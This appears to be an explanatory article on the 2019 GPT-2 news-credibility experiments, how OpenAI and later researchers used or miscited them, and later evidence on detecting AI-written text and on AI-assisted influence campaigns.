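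A general warning can work too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may present one side of an issue. The warning cut attitude change by about 48 percent. The disclaimer in Experiment 2 similarly suggested that someone might be trying to stir up anger. But the stories had no detectable effect on views even without it, so the experiment could not show whether the disclaimer protected anyone from persuasion.

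## How the study was used and what later evidence shows

OpenAI cited the surveys twice in 2019, first as a reason for caution about releasing language models and then as a reason to publish the largest GPT-2. Other researchers have often cited the study for a stronger claim than it tested. In later experiments, most readers could not reliably recognize AI-written text, and they found false news written by AI roughly as believable as false news written by people. Researchers still disagree about how serious the threat is, partly because influence campaigns need much more than text.

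### OpenAI's two uses of the findings

In August 2019, OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group had judged GPT-2's text credible, against 83 percent for the New York Times. It wrote that such results "make us generally more cautious about releasing language models", and released the 774M model in the same post. The 72 percent figure was for the best-rated text from the 355M model, which anyone had been able to download since May. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that a person had selected the samples.

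In November, OpenAI cited Experiment 3, in which the 1.5B model scored 6.91 on the credibility index and the 774M model scored 6.72. This time the results made OpenAI "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", because the increase in credibility seemed small.

The two uses are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The August figures compare GPT-2 with real journalism and suggest that a text generator can be convincing enough to misuse. The November figures compare the 774M model, which OpenAI had already released, with the 1.5B model, which it had not. If readers found the 1.5B model's stories hardly more believable, a propagandist would gain little by switching to it, however harmful the 774M model already was.

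This reasoning has a weakness when a company releases models in steps, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. In the 2019 figures, the steps from 355M to 774M and from 774M to 1.5B were 0.65 and 0.19 points, or 0.84 together. A long series of small steps could add up to a large change without any single release looking risky.

The survey was also too small to show that the last step was small. The margin of error was about 0.4 points, so the true difference could have been nearly 0.6, close to the earlier step that OpenAI called significant.

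The credibility survey measured believability, which is only one part of the risk. It did not address whether software could detect the text or whether people could adapt the models to produce propaganda. Solaiman and colleagues found that the larger models' text was harder to detect. At one common setting, a simple detector's accuracy fell from 88 percent on the smallest model's text to 74 percent on the largest's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that people could retrain GPT-2 on extremist writing to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

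OpenAI might well have made the same decision without the survey, because it had other reasons to publish. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, other organizations had released larger models since August, and it wanted to complete the staged release as a test case. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could reproduce the model.

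### How others have cited the study

Descriptions of the study's findings began to change almost immediately. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that people had believed GPT-2's outputs "to be genuine news articles" nearly as often as Times articles, although respondents had only rated how credible the stories were.

*Large Language Model Safety*, a 2024 survey by Shi, Shen and colleagues, reports that readers found the generated news "equally credible, or even more credible" than human-written stories. It mentions that GPT-2 continued the opening of a Times story, but omits that people had picked the best outputs and that the 355M model's stories scored lower. The claim "even more credible" is based on one of the eight texts from the two larger models.

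Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) cite the study twice in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. They write that GPT-2 could produce credible-sounding articles at scale without human intervention, which is a fair description of Experiment 3, although they attribute the average scores to the models' "best outputs". They also write that respondents found AI-generated news "equally or more credible" than human-written articles. Together, the two statements suggest that GPT-2 could match the Times with no one selecting its stories. Neither experiment tested this, because Experiment 1 used selected stories and Experiment 3 had no Times article for comparison.

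Kreps and colleagues are partly responsible for the error, because they made the same claim in their summary for the American Political Science Association without mentioning the selection.

### The forecast about larger models

Kreps, McCain and Brundage predicted in the journal article that much larger models probably would not be many orders of magnitude more capable. But Kreps and McCain had called GPT-3 "orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-2" in their Brookings article. The statements conflict unless "powerful" refers to size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2, but that need not make it more convincing by the same factor.

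The study could not have measured a gain of that kind. Its credibility index stops at 10, and the 1.5B model's stories already averaged 6.9. In Experiment 1, about 75 percent of readers called the larger models' stories credible, compared with 83 percent for the Times story, so a model that wrote as well as a Times reporter would have gained only about 8 percentage points.

Small gains can also add up within these limits. The 1.5B model has twice as many parameters as the 774M model and scored 0.19 points higher. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is almost seven doublings larger than the 1.5B model. If each doubling added 0.19 points, GPT-3 would score about 8.2, well on the way from "somewhat" to "very" credible. This is only an illustration, since the 0.19 may be due to chance, but it shows why a small gain between neighboring models is a poor basis for predicting the scores of much larger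 ones.

### Later tests of whether people recognize AI-written text

In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues asked participants to read short news articles and judge whether a person or a machine had written each one. Participants were right 76 percent of the time for the smallest model, about 62 percent for one close in size to the largest GPT-2, and 52 percent for the full GPT-3, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Clark and colleagues trained readers, but this raised accuracy on GPT-3 text only to 55 percent, according to *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025).

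Williams and colleagues compared 13 models, including GPT-2 itself. They showed 2,340 people in Britain a mixture of human-written and AI-written election disinformation, including the openings of news articles. GPT-2 and T5, the two oldest models, passed for human least often. Llama 3, from 2024, passed 62 percent of the time. Each participant saw 15 items of each kind from the same model, so repetitive phrasing probably made some models' writing easier to recognize as AI-written.

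When Williams and colleagues asked the models for disinformation, the five oldest produced 83.5 percent of all the answers that were incoherent or missed the point of the request without openly refusing it. Newer models have removed much of the work of discarding bad outputs. Experiment 1 could not have measured this improvement because it showed readers only the best few stories.

Some people, however, can recognize AI-written text very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge whether articles were AI-written. Half came from American publications and half were written by AI under the same headlines. The four people who rarely or never used AI for writing identified 57 percent of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written, but also flagged about 52 percent of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing.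 The five who often used AI for writing caught 93 percent and wrongly flagged about 4 percent. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles from three models.

The five readers noticed overused words, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. But one of them identified only 17 percent of the articles written by o1-pro, an OpenAI model from late 2024, and none when the researchers had prompted it to sound more human. Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, but the result means that AI-written text of that period still had recognizable features that most readers did not know to look for. Whether people are "largely incapable" of telling the difference, as Kreps and colleagues put it, therefore depends on which people a study recruits.

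Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between how they rated human-written and AI-written news fragments. The study adds less than its size suggests because about 98 percent of the fragments were AI-written, which left few human-written ones for comparison, and because the six models were old by 2026, with GPT-4o the most recent.

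In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers correctly identified the origin of AI-written text 58.6 percent of the time when it was false, but only 44.6 percent of the time when it was true. They may have taken falsehood as a sign that a machine wrote the text. If so, the true opening in the 2019 stories could have made it harder to tell that GPT-2 wrote them, as well as making them more credible.

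Results from other kinds of writing are similar. In one experiment covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognized 57 percent of AI-written academic texts and 64 percent of human-written ones.

The forecast thus looks too cautious about reliability and about how easily a model's text passes for human writing. It seems more accurate about the credibility of a single news story, since later models had little room to improve on GPT-2.

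### AI-written and human-written fake news

The 2019 experiments compared GPT-2's stories with real journalism. Kreps, McCain and Brundage did not compare false news written by AI with false news written by people, which is the comparison someone planning a disinformation campaign would want.

Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 Americans 20 false claims about COVID-19, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Participants judged the human claims accurate 49.6 percent of the time and GPT-4's claims accurate 36.3 percent of the time. But they were about equally willing to share them, at 11.6 percent for the human claims and 11.9 percent for GPT-4's. The 2019 study had also found that willingness to share varied less than credibility.

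The human-written claims came from fact-checking websites and earlier research, so many had presumably spread widely enough for someone to check them. GPT-4 wrote its claims in response to a one-line request for an incorrect statement about COVID-19, with no instruction to make it convincing. This experiment therefore compared successful human rumors with GPT-4's first attempts, whereas Experiment 1 had compared GPT-2's best attempts with one ordinary news report. The claims were also single sentences, which gave GPT-4 little chance to imitate a news story.

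In June 2023, Song, Suau and colleagues tested short articles on 1,601 people in Spain and Britain (*Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, 2025). The articles were about three false stories then in circulation, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines had created a new blood type. The abstract reports no significant difference in trust between articles written by people and those written by ChatGPT. However, one of the paper's analyses found that trust in ChatGPT's articles was 0.35 points higher, a statistically significant difference, on a scale that ran to 7 or 8 (the paper gives both).

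Some of that advantage comes from articles that rejected the false story and so were not disinformation. The 2023 version of ChatGPT had its largest lead, about 1.3 points, for articles denying the blood-type claim. For articles that supported a false story, its lead was small in the paper's estimates, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points depending on the subject.

In other comparisons, AI text sometimes did better and human text sometimes did. Spitale and colleagues, as described by Williams and colleagues, found that people recognized false tweets slightly more often when humans had written them than when GPT-3 had (scores of 0.92 and 0.89). Goldstein and colleagues found original propaganda slightly more persuasive than GPT-3's unedited versions. The differences are mostly small, and whether AI or human text does better seems to depend on how the researchers chose the texts. AI can be useful to a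 propagandist if it writes about as well as people do for much less money.

### How large the threat is

People who worry about AI misinformation usually stress this difference in cost. According to Williams and colleagues, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to produce almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of its 2016 campaign. A language model could produce that much in minutes. In the Brookings article, Kreps and McCain added that a campaign doesn't need to convince anyone, because it could produce so much "media noise" that citizens stop listening.

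The amount of AI-written news did rise quickly. Hanley and Durumeric, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that between January 2022 and May 2023 the number of AI-written articles rose by 57 percent on mainstream news sites and by 474 percent on disinformation sites. These growth rates don't measure how many people read the articles.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the effect of misinformation is limited mainly by readership. False stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce before generative AI, and a small minority of people consumes most of them. Adding more has little effect unless people want to read them and someone can distribute them to an audience. Better writing would also make little difference, because people who spread misinformation could already make it look credible when they wanted to.

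Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion from 78 political deepfakes (fabricated or altered recordings and images). They thought the threat to elections was exaggerated because crude fakes made without AI were far more common and worked just as well. Their evidence is only indirectly relevant to text, where AI saves a different kind of labor.

The disagreement is largely about whether a campaign is limited by a shortage of writers or of readers. GPT-2's successors help a great deal if it lacks writers, but if it lacks readers, they help only where better or more plentiful text attracts them. The 2019 experiments cannot settle this, because the researchers recruited the readers and paid them to read.

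### Evidence from real campaigns

As of November 2019, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no sign that anyone had built tools to do it. By 2024, Williams and colleagues could cite an AI-assisted network that supported Rwanda's ruling party and a Russian government bot farm that had used generative AI before the US Justice Department disrupted it.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked news site that began using GPT-3 in 2023. The site then published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. This is good evidence that AI can raise a real campaign's output without making it less convincing. However, as in the 2019 experiments, the readers were survey participants, so the study does not show that the site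 gained influence.

Two campaigns from 2026 give a better idea of what attracts an audience. That October, The Record reported that OpenAI had banned the accounts behind both (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The Iranian operation's AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

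This mostly supports the sceptics' point about distribution. The comments, which came closest to text produced easily in bulk, largely failed, while the more successful material had an institution or an established outlet behind it. But the Iranian articles also show how credible text can help win distribution, because if editors accepted them as the work of real journalists, the writing had to be convincing enough.

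OpenAI's account covers only the campaigns it caught using its own service. Williams and colleagues point out that operators may choose models they can run on their own computers, where no AI company would see what they write.
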